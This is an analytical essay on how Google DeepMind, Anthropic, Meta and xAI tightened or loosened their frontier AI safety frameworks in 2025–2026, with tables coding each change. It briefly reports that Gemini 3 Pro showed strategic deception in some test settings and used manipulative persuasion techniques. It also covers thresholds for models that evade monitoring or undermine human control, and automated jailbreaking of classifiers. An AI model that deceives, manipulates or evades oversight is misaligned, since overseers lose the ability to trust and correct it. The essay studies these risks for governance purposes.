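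The two research thresholds carry the framework's highest security recommendations, so a vaguer definition could eventually spare the company a lot of security work. But in September 2025, test results gave no sign that either threshold was near. The thresholds may have been closer than the RE-Bench results suggested, since by February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had reached a research threshold of its own. On the evidence available in September 2025, the change probably didn't loosen a binding commitment.

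### Safety cases, pauses and rivals

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind promised to update a model's safety case after release through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Under version 3.0, it "may" update the safety case if monitoring shows a need. The earlier promise would have applied to any model at a critical level, possibly including Deep Think. But the company reported that red teams were already continually testing Deep Think's safeguards, so keeping the promise would have added little to what it was already doing.

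Google DeepMind also deleted a sentence saying that, if the available safeguards were not good enough, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". That sentence never required a pause. The company kept its rule that it will not release a model at a critical level until an internal body has approved the safety case, and it extended the rule from general releases to all external ones. It no longer names the councils that might make such decisions.

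The new provision on rivals lets Google DeepMind consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is safe enough. A release adds less risk if a competitor's model is already equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's exception, the provision does not require the company to acknowledge using it or to stay more protective than the rival. It covers misuse but not the research thresholds.

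Zhu codes this as a loosening, but the direction is less clear. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend on" whether others adopted similar protocols. Version 3.0 removed that sentence, replacing a broad exception with a narrower one that is easier to use. The new exception would have been of little immediate use for CBRN risks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently applied their stricter safeguards.

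### Manipulation and internal use

In the same revision, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

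Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people recruited online. Some talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The rest read flashcards with common arguments about the same topics. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate money. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor.

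Models were therefore probably far from the manipulation threshold when Google DeepMind added it. The tests cost money, but the company was already researching manipulation, and a threshold that no model is near does not delay a release. Google DeepMind and OpenAI moved in opposite directions on this risk, and neither change seems to have affected what its developer could release that year.

The wider coverage of internal use could matter more. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that models able to accelerate AI research can be dangerous inside the company, even if it never releases them. Version 3.0 therefore requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment of a model at either research threshold. If a model reached one, the rule could hold up the company's own researchers, which would be very expensive. But the rule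 depends on thresholds that Google DeepMind had just made vaguer, and its models were not close to reaching either.

Flynn and colleagues announced both additions clearly. They also wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels. A reader could not tell from this that the research threshold had lost its only number. By Zhu's strict measure, the company did not clearly announce any of the 17 loosenings in version 3.0 or the 6 in version 3.1.

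### The CBRN alert that did not return

Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 covers "low to medium resourced actors" and requires that the help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company also changed its cyber threshold, replacing the requirement that attacks become at least ten times cheaper with the same test of expected harm.

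Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold under the old definition. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new one, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind said the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", but a company that wanted to avoid its CBRN obligations might have changed the definition in the same way.

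There are two reasons to doubt that reading. Google DeepMind concluded after further analysis that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, and its evidence had also changed. Experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro found that it offered little beyond time savings, and the company drew on preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial of whether language models help novices with physical tasks. Because the definition, the tests and the model all changed between August and November, outsiders cannot tell which change removed the alert.

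The company also kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. The threshold mattered in practice, but Google DeepMind had already put in place most of the measures it required, including the recommended security. Even if the new definition is looser, it therefore saved the company little immediate work.

### April 2026: Tracked Capability Levels

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. There are two of them. One covers help with CBRN weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out their seriously undermining human control. (Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use facts about one's own deployment.)

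A model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but not a full safety case. For CBRN weapons, an internal body must find that risk acceptable before external release. For stealth, the body must also find it acceptable before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security systems.

Google DeepMind's models were probably close to the CBRN level, because it sits below a critical level that the company had been unable to rule out the previous summer. But the company was already assessing CBRN risks and applying safeguards to models that had not reached the critical level, so the new duty mostly makes that practice compulsory. It is also hard to say when the duty begins. A member of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company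 doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm.

The stealth level is a more substantial change. Version 3.0 had an almost identical threshold but called it illustrative and attached no conditions to it. Google DeepMind must now periodically assess models that reach the level and add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Gemini 3 Pro's scores suggest that it was still some way below the level. The company can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the necessary inclinations. That judgement might be difficult to make, since outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances.

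Google DeepMind loosened its rule on retesting in the same revision. Under version 3.0, it reassessed an updated model if the update brought meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in performance. Under version 3.1, it does so only if it also believes that the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Like OpenAI's footnote on derived models, this change can save testing time on frequent releases. It may not save much, because version 3.0 already let the company skip steps where an earlier assessment remained appropriate.

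### Security Level 2+

RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights, numbered 1 to 5, by the attackers each should stop. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of specific measures. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind inserted a level of its own.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Recommended in version 3.1 for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Baseline for level 2+ |
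| 2+ | Also insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Models that have accelerated AI research |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | Models that can automate AI research |

Level 2+ and level 3 are meant to stop much the same attackers, but the suggested measures differ. For level 2+, they include:

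- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks for staff with sensitive access
- checks of training data for tampering
- isolated environments for untrusted inputs
- exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers
- threat hunting and incident response around the clock

Level 2+ does not include controls that stop any one person from gaining access alone, though Google DeepMind may add them at level 3. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for its own stricter standard. Such controls interfere with everyday research more than a background check or a monitoring team does.

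No public document states whether Google already met level 2+ in April 2026. The Deep Think model card shows only that Google's security matched level 2 in August 2025. But version 3.1 describes background checks and access restrictions as "baseline controls", and Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its February 2025 announcement that some of its practices might exceed the recommended levels. Google also sells security services to other companies, so it very probably had round-the-clock incident response. The checks on training data and the isolated environments are more likely to have required new work.

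The wording also gives Google DeepMind discretion. The measures are examples, so the company can leave any of them out. The security level applies only once a model reaches a critical capability level, and even then the company can decide that lower security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models. Legal obligations may also account for part of the cost, since signatories to the European code of practice are expected to guard against insiders and non-state attackers.

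### How strong a counterexample

A 10 to 6 majority is weak evidence by itself, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time if each change were a coin toss. The table therefore labels the main changes by how much they burden the company.

| Revision | Change | Direction | Incremental cost | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | Manipulation threshold | Added | Low | No |
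| Sep 2025 | Safety cases for large internal deployments | Added | High if triggered | Probably not |
| Sep 2025 | Research threshold loses "2x" and "can" | Loosened | High if triggered | Probably not |
| Sep 2025 | CBRN threshold redefined | Disputed | Low, safeguards kept | Probably not |
| Sep 2025 | Safety-case updates made discretionary | Loosened | Low | No |
| Sep 2025 | Rivals' models may affect releases | Disputed | Low at first | No |
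| Apr 2026 | Tracked level for CBRN | Added | Low | Probably not |
| Apr 2026 | Stealth threshold given conditions | Strengthened | Moderate if triggered | Unclear |
| Apr 2026 | Security Level 2+ | Strengthened | Low to moderate | Possibly, for cyber |
| Apr 2026 | Extra condition for retesting | Loosened | Low to moderate | Possibly |

Security Level 2+ is the best candidate for a burdensome tightening. Gemini's hacking scores were rising so quickly that a coder in April 2026 could reasonably have expected a model to reach the cyber threshold within a year. Google DeepMind raised the security standard for that threshold anyway, and explicitly covered insiders, some of whom Anthropic had excluded from its own standard eleven months earlier. This counts against the idea that developers generally weaken security requirements as their models approach thresholds.

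The higher security commitment is a weak counterexample, though, to the claim that tighter commitments put little burden on developers, because Google probably already had much of level 2+ in place and stopped short of the controls most likely to slow its researchers. The counterexample would be considerably stronger if it turned out that Google had to build most of the insider protections after April.

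## Anthropic, 2026: the pause commitment and the AI research threshold

Anthropic withdrew its most demanding security standard two months before Google DeepMind raised its own. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's remaining commitments to pause unilaterally and turned protection against state hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached its AI research threshold.

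The old policy had two research thresholds, and the one Anthropic was having trouble with in February was the less burdensome. That sequence may therefore not fit the cost-asymmetry hypothesis as well as it seems to.

### What was about to apply

Version 2.2's lower threshold was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher. For a model that crossed it, Anthropic needed an affirmative case and ASL-3 security, and it already had the security. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised a sabotage report on every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. If it had decided in February that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, it would have had little new to do.

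The upper threshold, for dramatically accelerating AI progress, required at least ASL-4 security, which protects model weights against states. Anthropic had not built this level of security. In a Roadmap outlook dated 22 February, Anthropic said it was plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027".

It is a close call whether the upper commitment was binding. Early 2027 was about a year away, and "plausible" may mean less than an even chance, the cut-off proposed earlier for a twelve-month period. With a twenty-four-month period, the commitment would almost certainly count as binding.

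### From requirements to recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

| Ability | Anthropic's duties in version 2.2 | Anthropic's plan in version 3.0 | Recommendation to the industry |
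|---|---|---|---|
| Automating an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security; affirmative case | No separate threshold; Risk Reports cover sabotage | Strong argument that models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage |
| Dramatically accelerating AI progress | At least ASL-4 security; affirmative case expected | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming, Risk Reports | Security at about RAND level 4; protection against all insiders |
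| Helping well-resourced teams build novel biological or chemical weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected | ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use | Security at about RAND level 4; much stronger defences against jailbreaks |

Under the recommendations, a developer at the research threshold should be able to argue that even insiders with full access, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 standard had to protect against.

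Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

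Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. The old policy required the company to hold back unless it could point to a careless competitor. Version 3.0 instead lets it go ahead unless it has good evidence that its competitors are either far behind or careful, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

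Version 3.0 also reversed the default for uncertain test results. Such a result counted as crossing a threshold under version 2.2, but the research threshold now applies only once Anthropic determines that a model has reached it. This matters a great deal because Anthropic finds it hard to rule out that a model has reached this threshold.

### What the new duties cost

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what Anthropic's models can do, the safeguards on them, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it. If a comparison with other developers is a major factor in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

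Anthropic's first report, published in February, is about 100 pages long. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment section alone is about 60 pages. The pilot sabotage report of 2025 took months of specialist work, so producing two to four of these reports a year probably keeps a permanent team busy. But Anthropic was already writing sabotage reports, and it calls a May 2025 document on its safeguards a "proto-Risk Report", so part of this work was not new. The reports also follow their own schedule, so a launch does not have to wait for one.

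The duty to obtain an external review was even easier to meet at first. It applies only if a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outside researcher could not judge the report's conclusions. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said none of its models yet required a review. METR reviewed the AI research section of the August report anyway, with access to a private version. Its review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the report's coverage ended.

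The third addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. The outcomes below come from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

| Goal | Target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Launch ambitious security research | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
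| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Finished by 8 July |
| Prototype of work under extreme security, first phase | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly finished, with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Finished and in use on internal traffic |
| Measures to uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
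| Automated red-teaming that beats the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

The red-teaming result is the most impressive. Anthropic had paid outsiders to find jailbreaks for its biological weapons classifiers. It compared their best jailbreaks with those of an automated system across eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programs had run for weeks or months.

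Anthropic did less well on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It had planned to check a sample of its training data regularly for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date, saying it wanted to think about which alignment goals were most effective. In July it had already relaxed one part of the goal, a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. The new deadline was 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text.

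Some of this work was expensive, especially the tests of how much productivity Anthropic's researchers would lose in isolated environments. But Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, and promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it has failed to reach it. The main penalty for falling short is embarrassment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic itself says missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on the company.

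### Four edits in four months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times between April and July, and two of those revisions changed the AI research threshold. Lowering the threshold tightens the policy because the safeguards then apply earlier.

| Version | When a model or the pace of progress meets the threshold | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | One threshold replaces two |
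| 3.1 (2 April) | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress is double what it would be without AI's help | Unclear, possibly lowered |
| 3.4 (8 July) | The same, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much | Raised |

Anthropic presented the April edit as a clarification. Readers had asked whether version 3.0 referred to doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of progress, which is harder to double because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. The edited threshold is therefore higher than it would be under the productivity reading.

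But the edit also removed the years 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Version 2.1 had implied growth in effective compute of roughly a thousandfold in a year. Version 3.1 gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace squares the gain, to 81-fold. If the example is realistic, Anthropic lowered the threshold considerably. It also allowed itself to count progress it expects but has not yet observed.

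Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added the second baseline and another condition. A continuing trend now has to seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas under version 3.1 it was enough that it "could lead to" this. Anthropic explained that it did not want the threshold to apply if progress was steady or slowing but still far faster than it would have been without AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in such a case AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

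This reasoning is sound, but Anthropic raised the threshold when it was very close to reaching it. In its August Risk Report, which covers models up to 15 July, a week after the edit took effect, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. With the policy's example baseline, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year, against the required 81-fold.

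METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. Under version 2.2's rule on uncertain results, a factor of 1.97 would hardly have counted as sufficiently far below the threshold.

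Yet Anthropic stood to gain little from loosening the threshold in July, because in February it had already removed the burdensome consequences of crossing it. Crossing it in July would mainly have obliged the company to continue with Roadmap projects and to obtain an external review that METR was already carrying out.

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May and changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. At first, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace, from the weapon's design to its release, the scarce expert the team would otherwise have to recruit. There are perhaps a few hundred such experts. However, the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

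According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it changed the threshold in both directions. A model now needs more ability to meet it, but a smaller catastrophe is enough. Models seem more likely to meet the harm requirement first and fall short on ability, because helping with parts of a task is much easier than replacing a specialist throughout, so the edit probably made the threshold harder to meet overall. The change may have mattered soon, since Anthropic's Roadmap had listed this ability among possible advances "in the next few months". A model that met the threshold would need ASL-3 protections on more subjects, which would block more legitimate biologists.

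The remaining changes are smaller. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust order an external review and veto the choice of reviewer. This places little burden on Anthropic unless the trust asks for something inconvenient. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose when it redacts a report, which it was already doing. It also cut the required recipients of the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the need to protect sensitive information. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November.

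### The November determination

Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors that it had met the research threshold. On 26 October it filed a prospectus for its stock market listing, which it later amended twice.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
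| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

In the last filing, Anthropic bases the determination on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it does not believe that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card judges a single model and the filing judges the pace of research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

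Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. Some people thought the determination was overdue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded four days before the filing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

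The determination brings Anthropic's plan for the research threshold into effect. Anthropic had expected to meet most of its Roadmap goals by then. It had finished the red-teaming, the policy proposals and most of the security research, but two relevant goals were not due until 1 January 2027. One is a system that investigates misuse automatically. The other is what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems.

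It is less clear whether external review is now compulsory. Judging by METR's experience, the next Risk Report will probably be heavily redacted, but the review rule applies only to reports that cover a model past the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that none of its current models has passed it. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications". Whether Anthropic has to delay anything depends on what it knows about its competitors. By 30 November it had stopped general releases of new advanced models, though none of these duties clearly required that.

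Version 2.2's requirement of security against states would not necessarily have applied in November, because progress fast enough to meet version 3.4's threshold might have been well below a thousandfold a year. But Anthropic would have had to show that progress was sufficiently far below that rate.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic justified the rewrite in terms close to the hypothesis. It wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that higher levels might be impossible to implement without collective action. It restructured the policy before reaching those levels. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

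Anthropic gave two further reasons. First, thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, particularly in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but slower laboratory studies gave unclear results. By the time those studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness, so there was little prospect of rules that would bind everyone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

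Anthropic's main example of the difficulty is RAND's judgement that security level 5 is "currently not possible", but Anthropic itself recommends roughly level 4 at both upper thresholds. Level 4 may not have been achievable either. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon, so the obstacle may have been smaller than it thought.

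Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it as more honest. Karnofsky argues that the company could always revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but that people easily got the impression it had committed to pause whatever happened, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Karnofsky also felt that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and had been pushing for the change since about early 2025, long before the company had trouble ruling out that a model had reached the AI research threshold. The rewrite is therefore unlikely to have been a last-minute reaction to Opus 4.6, although people who expect a commitment to bind may well try to change it a year ahead.

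In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Mowshowitz expects the new policy to have some influence on the company, but considers flexibility its basic principle. Mowshowitz's later commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), helps explain why flexibility was so valuable. On this reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The research threshold measures progress towards that goal, so a promise to stop there would hurt the business about as much as any promise the company could make.

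The case for replacing a strong promise with an honest weaker one depends partly on whether Anthropic would have broken the strong one. Its record contains no example of this. It put ASL-3 in place when it was required, after narrowing the definition of an insider. But protection against states would have been far more demanding, and Anthropic's explanation is good evidence that it did not intend to pause while others continued.

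A commitment can also do good before it takes effect, as the ASL-3 classifiers suggest. A firm requirement for state-level security might have had a similar effect on Anthropic's security teams. The Roadmap was meant to preserve this pressure, and it has produced results. But the company delayed the first phase of its work on extreme security by four and a half months and did little on physical security. Both would have been harder to do under a deadline that could stop a training run.

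The honesty argument is a better reason for telling people that Anthropic might not pause than for removing the requirement. The company could have kept the requirement and publicly invoked the existing exception when a careless competitor appeared, which would have forced it to name the risk when it mattered. Honesty also requires that people can see what has changed, and judging by Zhu's count, they mostly could not from the company's explanation of version 3.0.

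### Coding the 2026 changes

The table applies the twelve-month rule and uses evidence from around the time of each revision.

| Revision | Change | Direction | Incremental cost | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb | Remaining unilateral pause commitments removed | Loosened | High if triggered | Close call |
| Feb | State-level security at the upper research threshold made a recommendation | Loosened | High | Close call |
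| Feb | Uncertain results no longer count as crossing | Loosened | High if triggered | Close call |
| Feb | Affirmative case for automating junior researchers folded into Risk Reports | Mixed | Low | No |
| Feb | Risk Reports | Added | Moderate | No |
| Feb | External review of redacted reports | Added | Low at first | No |
| Feb | Roadmap | Added | Moderate, goals adjustable | No |
| Apr | Research threshold redefined (3.1) | Unclear | Low | No |
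| Apr | Trust can order reviews (3.2) | Strengthened | Low | No |
| May | Biological threshold redefined (3.3) | Mixed | Moderate if triggered | Possibly |
| Jul | Second baseline for research threshold (3.4) | Loosened | Low | No |
| Jul | Fewer employees receive unredacted reports (3.4) | Loosened | Low | No |

Anthropic's additions fit the claim that developers tighten commitments where doing so demands little of them. None of these additions can stop a training run or a release by itself, though the Risk Reports and the Roadmap took more work than most additions by other companies.

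The three close calls all concern the same decision about the upper research threshold, so they count as one piece of evidence for the claim about loosenings, though still the best from any of these revisions so far. Anthropic rewrote so much that it would probably have loosened some expensive commitments even if it had ignored cost. But it kept the ASL-3 protections, which it had already built and whose running costs had fallen sharply, and dropped the requirement for ASL-4 security, which it had not built. It gave the difference in feasibility as a reason.

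## Meta and xAI: a changed release rule and an abandoned numerical limit

Six weeks after Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitments, Meta removed the words "Stop" and "Do not release" from its own framework. In 2025 it had promised to stop developing any model it rated Critical for catastrophic risk and not to release any model it rated High. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, allows Meta to proceed in both cases if its safeguards are good enough. In June, xAI replaced two numerical limits with a general test of acceptable risk. It is doubtful that either company's promise was constraining it at the time, although both changes look like retreats from demanding promises.

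### Meta's old and new rules

| Rating before safeguards | Response in 2025 | Response from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Release |

Despite its label, the old High rule left unclear whether Meta could release a model after reducing its risk. The older wording, which Zhu sets beside the new one, also required Meta to implement mitigations that would reduce the risk to moderate levels, which would have little point unless Meta could then release the model. If it could, the old and new rules lead to much the same result. On a stricter reading, a High rating before safeguards ruled out release whatever Meta did afterwards, so the revision removed a real barrier. OpenAI's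 old Medium ceiling was ambiguous in a similar way.

Meta also made the rule stricter in two ways. If a model reaches High for chemical or biological weapons, Meta now needs "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack. Meta lowered the threshold for High too, so more models should reach it. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, and is now whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Zhu codes the new response to a High rating as a loosening but flags it as mixed.

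Meta may not require very strong evidence. Its example uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses questions that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. It could therefore pass even if it gave unsafe answers 60% of the time under attack. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models.

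### Would the old rule have blocked Muse Spark?

Version 2 is dated 7 April, and Meta released Muse Spark the next day. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, competitive with the leading models on many tasks but not ahead of them across the board. The timing raises the suspicion that Meta changed the rule so that it could release the model.

Meta's launch post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), reports that Muse Spark is not autonomous enough to pose loss-of-control risks and has strong safeguards in every risk category the company measured. Whether the old rule would have allowed the release depends on the model's ratings before safeguards for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, which the post doesn't give. The old rule allowed the release if both ratings were Moderate, and would have blocked it only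 on the strict reading if either was High.

The old framework may not have covered Muse Spark. At first, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* applied to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. By 28 March 2025, Meta had deleted "match or" without changing the version number. Meta's changelog doesn't record the edit, which Zhu found by comparing files. After the edit, the framework no longer covered models that only equalled their competitors. Going by Fortune's description, Muse Spark could have been such a model.

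That edit fits the hypothesis better than the "Do not release" line, because it narrowed the policy shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. But there is no sign that Llama 4 would have been rated High, so the edit probably did no more than spare Meta an assessment.

Version 2 reversed the edit and went further. It covers any model that is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's earlier models or that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Muse Spark is more capable than Meta's previous generation, so this tightening immediately applied to a finished model.

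### Open and closed release

Meta had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Muse Spark runs inside Meta's own products, which makes the new High rule much easier to satisfy.

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, it can filter requests and answers, limit how fast people use the model, watch for abuse and ban accounts. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can repair the safeguards the same day. None of this works once the weights are public. A user can leave out the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. To make an open model with High abilities safe, Meta would probably have to remove the dangerous knowledge so that further training could not restore it.

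Version 2's tests reflect this difference. Meta considers only attackers who can send prompts when it tests a closed model, but for an open one it also considers attackers who retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate how capable it could become. The same model could therefore be moderate if closed and High if open. Closed release makes it less likely that Meta has to act, and makes acting less burdensome if it does.

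"Deploy with mitigations" is thus workable for a closed model but close to a prohibition for an open one. If Meta read its old rule strictly, it had a legitimate reason to change it, since the rule would have blocked the release of closed models that Meta could make safe. It would also have had a commercial reason, and the two reasons are hard to separate because Meta changed its release strategy and its rule at about the same time.

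Meta states in its changelog that High went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" but gives no reason, although it promises in version 2 to justify every modification. In the launch post, it calls the framework "more rigorous" and doesn't mention the old rule. Zhu found that Meta clearly announced 27 of the revision's 81 material changes, partly announced 20 and did not mention 34.

### What Meta added

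Many of the 57 new commitments concern documents and responsibilities. Meta promises to publish a report on each frontier release, covering its risk ratings, test results, safeguards and reasons for deployment. It will also publish a description of how its models should behave and test whether they do. It named two executives responsible for the process and set out protections for employees who report violations. These commitments take staff time but don't restrict which models Meta can release.

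The new loss-of-control domain covers models that could defeat Meta's safety tests or evade its monitoring. It was also easy to add, because Muse Spark was not capable enough to need safeguards under it. Meta put nuclear and radiological weapons, and the control of physical machines such as drones, in a separate group for further research that places no conditions on release.

Two additions could delay a launch. Under the first, Meta provisionally rates a model High if it can solve at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category within ten attempts, and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. These include breaking into a network of several computers with standard defences. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved nearly all of Google DeepMind's hard challenges, so a competitive Meta model would very likely trigger the extra tests.

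The second rule covers trials on a small share of users. If a model is probably more capable in a risk area than earlier ones, Meta must carry out a preliminary assessment and deal with any materially higher risk before the trial. Both rules are much less burdensome than a halt, but they applied to models that Meta was about to release, so they are modest exceptions to the claim that developers tighten commitments only where doing so demands little of them.

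### xAI's example caps

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (February 2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, each with a placeholder limit of "X%" and an example figure. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok, its main model, stayed within the stated limits. The table compares the example figures with results from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Example cap | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking |
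|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 60% | 61% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% | 87% |
| Repairing lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | 76% | 79% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% | 37% |
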